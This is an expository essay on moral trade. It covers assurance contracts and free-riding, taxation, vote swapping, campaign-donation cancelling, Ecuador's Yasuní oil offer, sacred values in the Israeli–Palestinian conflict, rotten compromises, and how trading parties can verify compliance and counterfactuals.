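If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, each person has a reason to sign. But a single refusal then stops it, whether that person is irrational or the organisers have misjudged what she values. If the contract needs only 90 percent of the signatures, each person can hope that the others will reach the threshold without her.

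Forethought models this with 1,000 people who value consensium 1 percent as much as self-sims. Each can sign a contract to contribute $1 to consensium, which takes effect only if at least 900 people sign. Each signer then pays $1 for consensium worth $9 to her. If exactly 899 others sign, her signature brings the contract into effect and she gains $8. If 900 or more others sign, the contract would have taken effect without her, so signing loses her $1. The expected gain and loss from signing balance when everyone signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract then succeeds about 33 percent of the time.

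Larger gains help, but they have to be enormous. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.1 percent as much as self-sims, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it 0.001 percent as much, it succeeds only 0.001 percent of the time, even though each signer would get $900 worth of value for $1. In the model, people decide once, independently and at the same time. Organisers could instead draw 900 names and invite only those people, so that each knew her signature was essential, but then one refusal would stop the deal again.

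Some contracts also promise signers a small payment if too few people sign. That makes signing less risky, but it does nothing to stop people from free-riding in the hope that the contract will succeed without them. Another scheme, quadratic funding, attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone outside the group has to provide the matching money.

Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, show that the difficulty goes beyond particular contracts. They study schemes that fund a good efficiently and charge each participant according to how much she values it. In one example, two people have 3 and 4 units of wealth. If both take part, they produce 5 units of the public good and the first person keeps 1 unit of wealth, for a utility of about 4.2. If she stays out, the other person still produces 3 units and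 she keeps all her wealth, for a utility of about 5.2. The second person also does better by staying out if the first takes part. As the number of people grows, the cases in which everyone wants to join become rarer and eventually disappear. Forethought points out that such proofs cover only some kinds of one-shot scheme. It has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid.

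This is a problem for Krier, who expects AI delegates to lower transaction costs enough that people could agree to fund a local park, for example, without a central authority. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that low transaction costs aren't enough, because people first decide whether to bargain at all. Even when enforcing agreements costs nothing, the results in their model range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and very small transaction costs are enough to upset the efficient result. Krier's best example is a coalition of 10,000 residents who name a price for accepting a factory's pollution. The coalition can limit the payment to its members, which gives each resident a reason to join, but nobody can limit the benefits of a moral public good to the people who paid for it.

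Real people free-ride less than this theory predicts. Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in an experiment and found that players fell short of full efficiency, but by less than expected, particularly in larger groups. AI delegates might free-ride more. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play a three-player public goods game once, without binding agreements, and the models kept what they could have contributed. Across this and three similar games, the models cooperated most when they could sign contracts to pay each other for particular actions, or hand their decisions to a mediator. That is encouraging for small groups, but the models knew exactly what every player stood to gain, which wouldn't be true among millions of people with private values.

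Advanced AI could create a new way to free-ride. If it could predict who would accept a deal to fund a shared good, the organisers might invite only those people. Someone who expected this could alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about the good. The organisers would leave her out, and she would get what she had originally wanted without paying. If everyone reasoned this way, there would be no deal. The organisers could commit in advance to including anyone who had ever cared, but people could try to change their values first.

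Forethought also considers cooperation between agents that have no causal contact. Each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, and this would remove the incentive to free-ride.

### Social norms and taxes

Social norms make people contribute through praise, blame and the wish to think well of themselves. Forethought expects these norms to work in communities of hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, which may be too few to make a shared good worth funding. People also can't easily renegotiate a norm if the expected contribution is wrong or the punishment is too harsh.

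The human experiment that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses as a benchmark looks more hopeful. In each round, people chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group whose members couldn't. By the final rounds, about 93 percent chose the first group. But each group shared its common pot only among its own members, so anyone who left gave up that group's benefits. With a moral public good, people can leave and still benefit. Norms may be even weaker among AI agents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that reputation and sanctions are less effective when agents can be copied, replaced or run under changing identities.

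Taxation works at any scale a government can reach, because nobody can opt out. But people must also pay for things they don't value, and a minority's preferred goods may get no money. Friedman feared that a majority might stop taxing itself to help the unfortunate and start taxing an unwilling minority for its own benefit. He saw no safeguard except the self-restraint and goodwill of voters.

A small tax may also achieve nothing. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, argues that people who already donate will cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the state transfers, so such a tax adds to the total only after private giving has fallen to zero. This problem doesn't arise in Forethought's example, because nobody there gives voluntarily, but the coordinated budget amounts to a 99 percent tax on everyone's wealth. Christiano thinks his argument supports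 redistribution of roughly 30 to 70 percent.

### When people's preferences change the result

Coordination doesn't help if people always spend the same fraction of their resources on shared goods. Someone who gives 5 percent will still give 5 percent when each dollar does a billion times as much good. Forethought points out that people today rarely give much more after learning that a charity is far more effective than they had thought.

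Dividing resources among many people can also reduce spending on a shared good if they can't coordinate. Suppose each person's utility is √*x* + 0.1√*g*, so that personal and shared spending both have diminishing returns. By Forethought's method, a single ruler would spend about 1 percent of all resources on the shared good. If 100 people divided the same resources and didn't coordinate, they would spend only about 0.01 percent on it, because their personal wants would be much further from being satisfied than the ruler's. If they coordinated, they would spend 50 percent.

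A ruler sometimes spends more on the shared good than even a coordinated population would. If everyone needs one unit of resources to fully satisfy their personal wants, and cares too little about the shared good to give up any of that unit, a ruler with 1,000 units spends 999 on the shared good. A hundred people with the same total spend 900.

People also need some aims in common. If they share none at all, there is nothing for them to fund together.

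### Spreading power while keeping a tax collector

Forethought recommends distributing power widely, because the gains grow with the number of people who share a good. But it warns against dividing power among millions of independent communities that nobody can make contribute, and favours a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. Rival powers have no such government above them. A government strong enough to collect most of their wealth would concentrate power in whoever controlled it, which distributing power widely is supposed to prevent.

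A few governments might be enough to arrange joint funding. Suppose the 10 billion people in Forethought's example live in ten equal blocs, and each bloc can tax its citizens for whatever they vote for. If one bloc acts alone, a dollar from each citizen buys a billion dollars of consensium, which is worth 0.005 to each of them. They would rather spend the dollar on self-sims, which are worth 0.025. If six blocs act together, a dollar from each citizen buys consensium worth 0.03 to each, so they prefer consensium. Ten governments would have to reach an agreement, rather than 10 billion individuals. Each bloc would still be tempted to let the others pay, but the governments could watch one another far more easily than 10 billion people could.

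This works only if the blocs answer to their citizens. If each had a single ruler who cared only about his own self-sims and consensium, ten people would share the cost instead of 10 billion. They would fund consensium only if each valued it more than a tenth as much as self-sims.

Citizens might also prefer to fund a good for a smaller group they belong to. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to his nation a hundredth as much as his self-sims, and consensium a ten-thousandth as much. He can coordinate with a billion fellow nationalists to fund a national project, or with all 10 billion people to fund consensium. The national project gives him ten times as much value per dollar, so he chooses it, and his bloc's taxes go to a good that the other nine billion people may not want.

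## Do people accept moral trades when offered them?

The case for moral trade so far has relied on people accepting deals that leave them better off by their own values. Since 2000, campaigners, a company and a government have offered such deals to the public, and psychologists have tested how people react to peace deals that involve things they hold sacred. People swap one vote for another quite readily, but some become angrier when a deal adds money for something they believe nobody should sell.

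### Swapping votes

Legislators have long traded votes. Ordinary voters began doing so on a noticeable scale in the 2000 US presidential election, when the Democrat Al Gore and the Republican George W. Bush were almost level in the polls and Ralph Nader of the Green Party was taking votes from Gore. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes there, so a vote for Nader could hurt Gore in a swing state like Florida but made no difference in a safe state like Massachusetts.

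Suppose a voter in Florida prefers Nader to Gore and Gore to Bush, while a voter in Massachusetts prefers Gore to Nader and Nader to Bush. If they both vote for their favourite, Gore gets a vote in Massachusetts, where he doesn't need it. If they swap, each candidate still gets one vote, but Gore gets his in Florida. Nader loses nothing, because his aim was to win 5 percent of the national vote, which would have qualified his party for federal funding.

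This trade requires two voters who disagree somewhat but agree on a good deal. If they ranked the candidates identically, each could cast the most useful vote in their own state without a partner. If one of them preferred Bush to Gore, they would have nothing to swap. Vote swapping therefore mostly attracts people who are already close to being allies.

William Cody launched one of the matching sites, voteswap2000.com, on 26 October 2000, less than two weeks before the election. Four days later California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, threatened its owners with prosecution, and they switched off the matching system. By then it had paired 5,041 people. Nobody knows how many kept their word, since the ballot is secret. Other sites stayed open, and one later estimated that voters had arranged about 16,000 swaps across all the sites, including some 1,400 in Florida, where Bush's 537-vote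 win gave him the presidency.

The owners of two sites and two people who had wanted to use them sued. Nearly seven years later, a federal appeals court ruled that Jones had violated their right to free speech. In *Porter v. Bowen*, Judge Fisher (2007) wrote for the court that swapping differs from vote buying, which is illegal, because someone who sells a vote makes a private profit, while a swapper gains only a slightly better chance of the election result they want. He called honest swaps without money "at the heart of the liberty safeguarded by the First Amendment". Fisher accepted that people could commit fraud on the sites by pretending to live in a swing state, swapping the same vote several times, or lying about how they would vote. But California had no evidence that anyone had done so, both sites had warned their users about the risk, and shutting down the matching systems went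 further than the state could justify.

Swapping had resumed by 2004, when sites such as VotePair matched voters, and it has continued since. At the British election of 2015, VoteSwap paired Labour and Green supporters to keep the Conservatives out. It collected more than 10,000 pledges, according to the BBC's *Election 2015* (2015). A non-partisan site, Swap My Vote, had just over 1,000 sign-ups in its first week, and *Think your vote won't count at the general election?* (Stone, 2017) reports that users went on to swap 10,000 votes. In the American election of 2016, the organisers of TrumpTraders.org claimed 45,000 sign-ups. On the eve of the 2024 election, The Intercept (2024) reported that SwapYourVote.org had the support of more than 8,000 voters. Many of its users wanted to protest against American policy on Gaza without helping Donald Trump. The site matched each swing-state voter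 who would vote for Kamala Harris with two safe-state voters who would vote for someone else.

These figures count different things, and nobody can check any of them against actual ballots. Even the largest is tiny compared with the more than 150 million people who voted in the 2024 American election.

### Do swaps change anyone's vote?

*A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping* (Coppock 2018) reports an experiment run with TrumpTraders.org during the 2016 election. Coppock expected swaps to have little effect because a small-party supporter willing to swap her vote to Hillary Clinton is probably worried enough about Trump to vote for Clinton anyway. Her partner would then be changing his own vote in return for one Clinton would have received without the swap, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust.

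The experiment covered 4,500 third-party supporters in battleground states who had asked for a partner. Coppock randomly chose 500 of them to receive no partner, and the site tried to match the rest with Clinton supporters in safe states. In a survey after the election, 25 percent of respondents from the group of 500 reported voting for Clinton, compared with 57 percent of respondents from the other group.

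So about a quarter of these voters would have supported Clinton without any deal, but roughly another third seem to have changed their vote because of the swap. The effect of completing a swap could be larger, since only 37 percent of those assigned to matching reported a successful one. But the evidence is thin, because only 218 of the 4,500 people answered the survey, and if both groups answered at about the same rate, only about two dozen of them had no partner. Coppock also relied on people's own reports of their votes, and people who broke a promise might not admit it. We can be fairly confident that swaps changed some votes, but much less confident about how many.

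Coppock suggests two possible reasons why a stranger's vote in a safe state makes such a difference, even though it cannot affect who becomes president. Voters may feel a mild obligation to their partner, or they may take the partner's vote as permission to break their own rule of always voting for the candidate they believe in. The second explanation would be encouraging for moral trade, because it would mean that people with a principle against compromise can sometimes compromise if somebody else upholds the principle on their behalf.

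### Why vote swapping stays small

Legal threats held back the first vote-swapping sites, but swapping stayed small even after the courts cleared it. Swapping is only useful where a vote matters much more in one place than in another, and even there one side may have too little to offer. The polling expert John Curtice told the BBC in 2015 that he could see how Labour would benefit from swaps with the Greens, but not how the Greens would, because there was hardly a constituency where a Green vote would keep the Conservatives out. Tom de Grunwald, the founder of Swap My Vote, described the same limitation in Byline Times' *Tens of Thousands Expected to 'Vote Swap'* (2024), since the Greens had only four target seats.

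De Grunwald doesn't want the practice to last. He hopes Britain will adopt proportional representation, which would make his site unnecessary. Every site also has to find its users again at each election.

Partners have to trust each other, but only 54 percent of the people in Coppock's survey thought users of vote-swapping sites could be trusted to keep their promises. Many people swap despite their doubts, because they have little to lose. Tim Killeen, who swapped a vote in Tamworth for one in Twickenham, told the BBC that his own vote wouldn't have counted anyway, so it would hardly matter if his partner let him down. A state that gave up territory or weapons in a trade would have much more to lose if its partner broke the agreement.

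Vote swapping is also weak evidence of how rivals would respond, since nearly all of it takes place between people on the same side of politics. De Grunwald told Byline Times that almost all his users were progressives. One exception was Balanced Rebellion, an American campaign in 2016 that paired disappointed Trump supporters with disappointed Clinton supporters so that both would vote for the Libertarian Gary Johnson. Their original votes would roughly have cancelled out, like Rebecca's and Christopher's donations to the gun campaigns. The organisers claimed to have matched more than 60,000 people by September, though these people already disliked their own party's candidate.

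### Cancelling campaign donations

Repledge, a company that Eric Zolt founded with two colleagues, planned to do with campaign money what Rebecca and Christopher did. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) repeats an example from the *Washington Post* in which Barack Obama's supporters pledge $60,000 and Mitt Romney's pledge $50,000. Repledge would send $100,000 to charities the donors chose and the remaining $10,000 to Obama's campaign.

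Repledge asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, whether this was legal. The FEC's *Certification* (2012) shows that on 10 May the commissioners split three to three on each of two draft answers, and those who opposed the first draft supported the second. Repledge therefore had no clear legal advice, and its site went offline before anyone could use it to trade.

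Ord's account ends here and presumes that the legal uncertainty was to blame. But Repledge applied again in 2015, and this time the FEC (2015) concluded that the company could run the scheme without filing reports about it. That removed the main legal obstacle, but no large market followed. In October 2020 the computer scientist Eric Neyman was still proposing to build such a platform. In *Getting money out of politics and into charity*, Neyman (2020) expected difficulties with the law, with sceptical donors and with finding charities that would appeal to both sides.

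Donors have some good reasons to be sceptical. Repledge's method preserves the difference between the two campaigns' funds but changes their ratio. In the example above, Obama's side starts with $6 for every $5 on Romney's side and ends with $10,000 while Romney's side has nothing. Cancelling equal sums therefore helps the side with more money if elections depend on the ratio of spending, though neither side loses if they depend on the difference. This advantage would be negligible while most money bypassed the platform, and serious only if the platform succeeded.

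Ord suggests letting donors name their own rate of exchange. A donor might agree to give up each dollar of her campaign money if the other side gives up at least 80 cents. If her opponents ask for the same, both sides would accept any rate from 80 cents to $1.25 of their money for each of her dollars. But if each side thinks its own campaign is so much more effective that it demands $1.25 for every dollar it gives up, they can't agree on a rate. Donors who care enough to fund a campaign may well be the people most likely to think this way.

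A donor might also suspect that her opponents never meant to fund their own campaign. Someone who was going to give $1,000 to Oxfam anyway could pledge it to the Republicans, wait for a Democrat to match it, and see both sums go to charity. He would cancel a real donation to the Democrats at no cost to himself. Collecting the money in advance would not prevent this, because he is happy for his money to go to Oxfam.

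Ord also points out that the election rules wouldn't apply to a site for opposed charities, such as groups for and against gun control. But donors to those charities would have the same reasons for doubt.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered the rest of the world a much larger moral trade. Ecuador would never extract the oil from three fields if other countries and private donors paid it $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what it expected to earn by drilling. The Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields held about 850 million barrels, roughly a fifth of the country's known reserves. They lie partly under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. The park has an extraordinary number of species, and some of the Indigenous people in the area avoid all contact with outsiders.

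In Ord's terms this was a mixed moral trade. Foreign donors would get a forest and a stable climate, which they valued on moral grounds, and Ecuador would get money to spend on its own needs. The United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund to receive the payments. Correa abandoned the plan in August 2013 and blamed the rest of the world. By then the fund had received about $13 million, less than half a percent of what Ecuador had asked for, although donors had promised more. The state oil company began pumping in 2016.

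The simplest explanation is free-riding. The forest and its carbon were a moral public good, but no assurance contract was strong enough to hold governments to a shared contribution, and there was no world government to tax them.

Donors also had doubts about what they were buying. Ecuador promised to return the money if it ever drilled, but a later government might have refused to pay. Germany's parliament had supported the plan, but its development minister, Dirk Niebel, declined to pay into the fund, partly because he feared setting a precedent. If one country could charge for leaving its oil alone, any other could do the same, and it would become hard to distinguish selling restraint from demanding a ransom.

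Ten years after the plan collapsed, Ecuadorians voted by about 59 percent to 41 to stop drilling in the ITT fields, although nobody was offering to pay them. Some of the money Ecuador sought from foreign governments in 2007 may therefore not have been necessary. But the vote doesn't show that Ecuador would have protected the forest without payment then, because it came after years of campaigning and several years of drilling.

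### Values people won't put a price on

Disgust at the idea of an exchange had little effect in any of these cases. Donors thought Ecuador's price was too high or its promise too weak, but few found it shameful to pay for a forest. People react very differently when someone puts a price on something they consider sacred.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies sacred values, which a community treats as too important to weigh against money or convenience. He calls it a taboo trade-off when someone weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against a sum of money, and a tragic trade-off when someone has to choose between two sacred values, such as one life and another.

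In an experiment that Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, some people read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs. Others read about an administrator with one liver and two dying children. Those who read about the two children respected the administrator more if he took a long time to decide. Those who read about the money thought less of him if he took a long time, even when he saved the boy as they wanted, because he had treated the boy's life as something that might have a price.

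This is a problem for anyone who proposes a moral trade, because they are asking the other party to do what the administrator did. A negotiator may cause offence just by asking how much a holy place is worth.

Tetlock also found that people can be flexible about their taboos. If someone explains that the hospital could use the $1 million to save other patients, people see the choice as a tragic trade-off and find it easier to accept. Such results led some researchers to conclude that most such values are only "pseudosacred", and that people will compromise once they would lose enough by refusing. An obvious weakness of the laboratory work was that most participants were North American students who were considering imaginary cases and had nothing at stake.

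### Offers of peace in Israel and Palestine

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied this question among people living through a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

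All the participants opposed the compromises the researchers proposed. Some also said they would never accept such a compromise, however much their people gained from it. The researchers called these people moral absolutists and took this answer as the sign of a sacred value. Among the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists about giving up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 percent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes. Roughly four in five refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

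The researchers then described hypothetical peace deals that would create two states. A third of each sample, chosen at random, considered a basic deal that required a painful concession. Another third considered the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest considered the same deal with a symbolic concession by the other side. The researchers ran two such experiments with each group. One set of offers for each group looked like this:

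| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
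| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Settlers and students who were not absolutists were less angry about the deal and less supportive of violence against it when it included the added benefit, as an economist would expect. Absolutist settlers and students were angrier and more disgusted when the deal included the benefit than when it did not, and they showed more support for violent opposition. Absolutist refugees showed the same pattern.

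Some versions of the deal offered peace instead of money. One promised the settlers a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism, and another promised the Palestinians a life free of Israeli violence. These promises also backfired. Offering peace as a reward for giving up something sacred can therefore have the same effect as offering a bribe. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use moral trade to keep the peace, because peace is the main thing such a trade has to offer.

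Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' anger in all three groups. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half. The odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response fell by three-quarters, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell by nearly half. The overall fall in settlers' support for violence had borderline statistical significance, so it is less certain than the fall in their anger.

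### Why money hurts and a concession helps

Ginges and colleagues think people follow a moral rule against measuring sacred things on the same scale as ordinary ones. A larger payment makes the measuring more obvious, so it is more offensive. If a settler believes God gave the land to the Jewish people, an offer of $100 billion for it implies that the people making the offer think he might sell.

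A symbolic concession does not insult people in this way. When Israel gives up what it regards as a sacred right, Palestinian refugees are no longer the only ones losing something sacred. People seem to want both sides to bear comparable losses, even if the other side's loss brings them no practical benefit. The researchers also checked whether concessions win support by persuading people that the deal would work. Concessions did not seem to raise people's confidence that the two sides would carry it out peacefully.

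Two leaders the team interviewed in 2006 said similar things. Ghazi Hamad of Hamas did not object in principle to a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders, but he wanted Israel to apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948 before negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Each side found it very hard to make the statement the other wanted.

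The absolutists were more hostile to a better offer, which suggests that they weren't bluffing. Someone who says he will never sell only because he wants a better offer should be less hostile when he gets one, at least in a survey where nobody is negotiating with him.

The experiment measured anger and support for violence, but a less angry refugee may still reject the deal. The researchers measured support for violence partly by asking participants to predict how much their own people would support it. The deals were also hypothetical, whereas real negotiations last for years, during which leaders can prepare the public for a concession or stir up anger about it.

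These results don't fit the diagrams of bargaining theory well. On Ord's graph, a side payment moves an option towards the region that both parties accept, but for someone with a sacred value, it can move the option further away. We also can't describe that value by giving it 9 points out of 10, or even 99 out of 100, because the person denies that any number of points on other issues could make up for its loss. Two groups with sacred values can still trade if each keeps what is sacred to it and concedes only ordinary things, but this is much harder when both consider the same city sacred.

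### Does the effect appear elsewhere?

The same researchers have reported similar reactions in other countries. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran's account of interviews, surveys and experiments with Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. In these studies, material offers could backfire in disputes over religious matters, such as Jerusalem and sharia law, or over causes that at first had no religious meaning, such as the Palestinian right of return and Iran's right to nuclear capability.

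In a 2010 study, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, including Atran and Ginges, surveyed Iranians about deals in which Iran would give up its nuclear programme. For a small but politically important minority, nuclear energy had become a sacred value, and these people grew angrier when a deal included economic rewards or the threat of economic punishment. The researchers found this reaction only to deals about nuclear energy, not to deals about nuclear weapons.

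Uranium enrichment is too recent for anyone to have inherited a sacred attachment to it from their ancestors. If people can come to regard a policy as sacred within a few years, groups bargaining over something new, such as territory in space, may come to regard that as sacred too. A settlement that avoids every existing taboo could still run into a new one that forms around the settlement itself. But if values can become sacred this quickly, they may also stop being sacred.

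All these findings on political conflicts come from an overlapping circle of researchers, so independent replications would be more useful than further results from the same circle. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod defend the work because the team surveyed random samples of people involved in the conflict, while most earlier researchers relied on American college student volunteers. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show how common the effect is elsewhere. Even in the original samples, the people who were not absolutists welcomed a better offer. Whether a payment helps or hurts therefore depends on how many people on each side are absolutists and how much influence they have. Ginges and colleagues think a shift of a few percentage points in a leader's popularity can decide an election, so a payment that enrages a minority could still prevent a deal that most people accept.

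### Rotten compromises

Some philosophers think people are right to refuse certain deals, however well designed the offer is. Avishai Margalit makes this case in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), where he contrasts two pictures of politics. In the economic picture, everything has a price and can be traded. In the religious picture, some things are holy, and bargaining over them betrays them. He thinks politics needs both pictures, and that each goes wrong without the other.

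Margalit mostly favours compromise. He thinks that peace often justifies giving up some justice, and he criticises people who treat every concession as treason. But he makes an exception for "rotten compromises", which are agreements to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning a regime of cruelty and humiliation that treats people as if they were not human. He thinks we should never agree to one, even for the sake of peace.

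One of his examples is the agreement over slavery in the US Constitution. Northern and southern delegates disagreed about slavery, but both wanted a union, and the north accepted protections for slavery to get one. Both sides preferred the result to having no deal, so by the standards of the earlier sections this looks like a successful trade. But the enslaved people, who were harmed by it, had no part in the bargain. Another of his examples is the agreement at Yalta in 1945 to send Soviet citizens back to Stalin's Soviet Union, including those who didn't want to go.

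A defender of moral trade could reply that the northern delegates may have been wrong about what would happen without the deal. If the south had formed its own country, slavery might have ended sooner or lasted longer, and a consequentialist would want to know which. Margalit would prohibit such an agreement either way, because he thinks a person who signs one takes part in the cruelty it protects. People who judge deals only by their outcomes will find this hard to accept, since it could require them to refuse an agreement that would leave even the victims better off.

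### Paying in the same moral currency

Negotiators have several ways to avoid the anger that comes from putting a price on something sacred. The simplest is to exchange like for like. Participants in Tetlock's experiments accepted that one life might have to be weighed against another, and Fisher made a similar legal distinction, protecting the exchange of votes for votes but not of votes for money. In Ord's case of the two friends, Paul gives up meat for the sake of the poor, so he need not think of his diet as something he sold for his own benefit.

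This gives pure moral trade an advantage over mixed moral trade. Offering a religious group money to give up a holy mountain would probably cause outrage. An environmental group that wanted the mountain might do better by offering to protect a holy river it had planned to dam. But this kind of trade requires each side to have something the other considers sacred, and the two things must seem comparable. A group that can offer only money therefore can't make such a trade.

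Symbolic concessions, such as an apology or formal recognition, use up no land or money, but they can still be very hard for the people who make them. In the Israeli and Palestinian experiments, each symbolic concession required the other side to renounce a sacred claim, recognise a claim it had always denied, or apologise. A government that makes such a statement without meaning it may convince nobody. One that does mean it may anger its own absolutists, so the concession can move anger from one side to the other instead of removing it.

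Ord also mentions a virtual currency that people could exchange only for moral services. He thinks it might ease anxiety about trading sacred values for ordinary ones, but says it would have drawbacks. A person might earn credits by giving up meat for a month, then use them to get someone else to volunteer at a hospice. She could not spend them on a holiday, so nobody could accuse her of trading her principles for personal gain.

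Such a currency would be difficult to keep separate from money, however. Suppose people could earn 10 credits either by giving $500 to charity or by going a month without meat. Everyone could then work out that a month without meat was worth $500. Ord's currency would avoid this only if it excluded charitable donations, which are among the easiest moral services to trade and to check. But people may not make the calculation, or may not mind the result as long as nobody mentions it. Tetlock's finding that a new description can make a taboo trade-off acceptable gives some reason to expect this.

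All three methods change how an offer looks to the people who receive it, so they respond to Tetlock and to Ginges and colleagues, but not to Margalit. The agreement over slavery would have been just as rotten if the South had given up something it held sacred in return, or used credits it had earned by good works. A method that makes people less angry about a deal could even be dangerous when they have good reason to be angry.

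Groups could try to agree in advance that some things are not for sale. Margalit's limit is narrow enough that people with very different values might accept it, but it protects only human beings, and the groups in Forethought's examples also disagree about animals and digital minds. Suppose a settlement let each group do as it liked with the digital minds in its own territory. A group that believed these minds could suffer might see the settlement as a promise to tolerate slavery. Another group, which thought of them as ordinary software, would see no victims and might offer extra galaxies to get the first group to agree. If the first group held its view as a sacred value, this offer would probably make it more opposed to the settlement.

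## How can each side check what the other does, would have done and values?

People who trade on moral grounds usually know less about each other than a shopkeeper and a customer do. Each side may be unable to tell whether the other is keeping its promise, or whether it would have done the same thing anyway. Each also has to rely on the other's own account of how much it cares about the issue.

### Seeing whether the other side keeps its word

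Ord expects factual trust to be a bigger problem for moral trade than for ordinary trade. He compares moral trade with buying fruit from a neighbour's garden, where the buyer may worry that the apples will go bad early and the seller that the banknote is fake, but both watch the goods change hands and the exchange is soon over. Victoria, however, is paying for what Paul eats over several years, when she isn't there to see it. Some moral trades are easier to observe, such as when two legislators swap votes on two bills and only have to trust each other until both have voted.

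The easiest remedy is an occasional check. Paul can ask to see Victoria's donation receipts at the end of the tax year, and either of them can call off the deal if the other has stopped. This turns a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one with no known end, so each has a reason to keep going as long as they value the future of the deal more than what they would gain by cheating now. Custom also helps. The police would probably not do much about a greengrocer who kept back a dollar of change, yet most people buy their vegetables without worrying. Ord thinks similar customs might develop around moral trade if it became popular enough.

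Nobody can legally force Paul to eat vegetables, just as courts don't force an actor to make a film he has signed up for. The actor pays damages instead, and people in a moral trade can get the same effect by each putting a deposit into escrow.

A large enough deposit can make up for weak inspection. In the gun example, Rebecca gains 700 points by secretly funding her campaign while Christopher gives to Oxfam. Suppose Christopher has a 10 percent chance of catching her, and she values each dollar of her deposit at 1 point. She has a reason to stay honest only if the deposit is more than $7,000, seven times the donation at stake. If his chance of catching her is 1 percent, the deposit has to be more than $70,000.

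Escrow also can't hold wealth its owner doesn't have yet, as Forethought points out, which is a problem for deals about unclaimed galaxies. And rival powers may not find a bank that neither could seize. In the past they have relied more on inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arsenals with satellites and, later, site visits. Forethought worries that it could be relatively easy for one side to secretly build up the technologies it would need to break away from a deal about advanced AI.

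Some terms of a moral trade would be harder to inspect than missiles. If the utilitarians in the Milky Way deal broke a promise about what they would do in the Andromeda galaxy, the light showing this would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way. If a group promised to treat digital minds well, it could break that promise inside a data centre, where satellites couldn't see it.

### What would have happened anyway

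Victoria could inspect everything Paul does and still not know whether he would have given up meat without the deal. A contract penalizes something a court can establish, such as a missing donation. There is no record of what Paul would have done without the deal, because it never happened. Ord therefore thinks contract law can do nothing about counterfactual trust.

Shoppers seldom have to ask what a seller would have done without the sale. Jeff Kaufman (2014) observes in *Counterfactual Trust* that nobody who buys milk worries that the shop would otherwise have given it away. He thinks that when the question does arise in ordinary trade, it nearly always involves extortion. Suppose your neighbour is considering a second storey that would block your view of the ocean. If you value the view more than he values the extra floor, you would both be better off if you paid him not to build. But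 you can't tell whether he wants the floor or only wants your money, and Kaufman suspects that this is why society prohibits such payments.

Kaufman points out that if many people were willing to pay others to give up meat, some might eat it only so that they could be paid to stop. Records of past behaviour are therefore most useful if they date from before anyone expected to be paid. Rebecca could show that she gave $1,000 to gun rights groups in each of the five years before she heard of moral trade, and a government could produce budgets and plans drawn up before negotiations began. This kind of evidence becomes less useful as people learn that a record of doing harm can earn them money.

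Doubt about what someone would have done without a deal usually makes the deal less valuable, but not worthless. Suppose Victoria thinks that each year there is a 10 percent chance that Paul would have become a vegetarian on his own and stayed one. A one-year deal then adds 0.9 vegetarian years on average. In the tenth year of a ten-year deal, there is only about a 35 percent chance that he would still have been eating meat without it, and the whole deal adds less than six vegetarian years on average.

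Ord therefore thinks the problem is smallest when a deal covers a short period, such as a year, and when the parties are friends or know each other to be honest. Short terms don't remove the problem, because if Paul loses his taste for meat, he still has a reason to keep quiet about it whenever the deal comes up for renewal. But Victoria can at least stop paying once she notices.

Short-term agreements would matter even more while groups are still reflecting on their values. A group that promises today to protect animals might come to care about them within 20 years even without a deal. Under a long agreement, its partner would then still be making concessions for protection the group would have provided anyway.

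Friendship also has a disadvantage in moral trade, because friends care about each other and might have done the favour for nothing. This is less of a problem between enemies. If one group says it wants to mine a mountain that another considers holy, the believers needn't worry that the miners would have spared it out of kindness, but they still need to consider whether the miners ever intended to dig.

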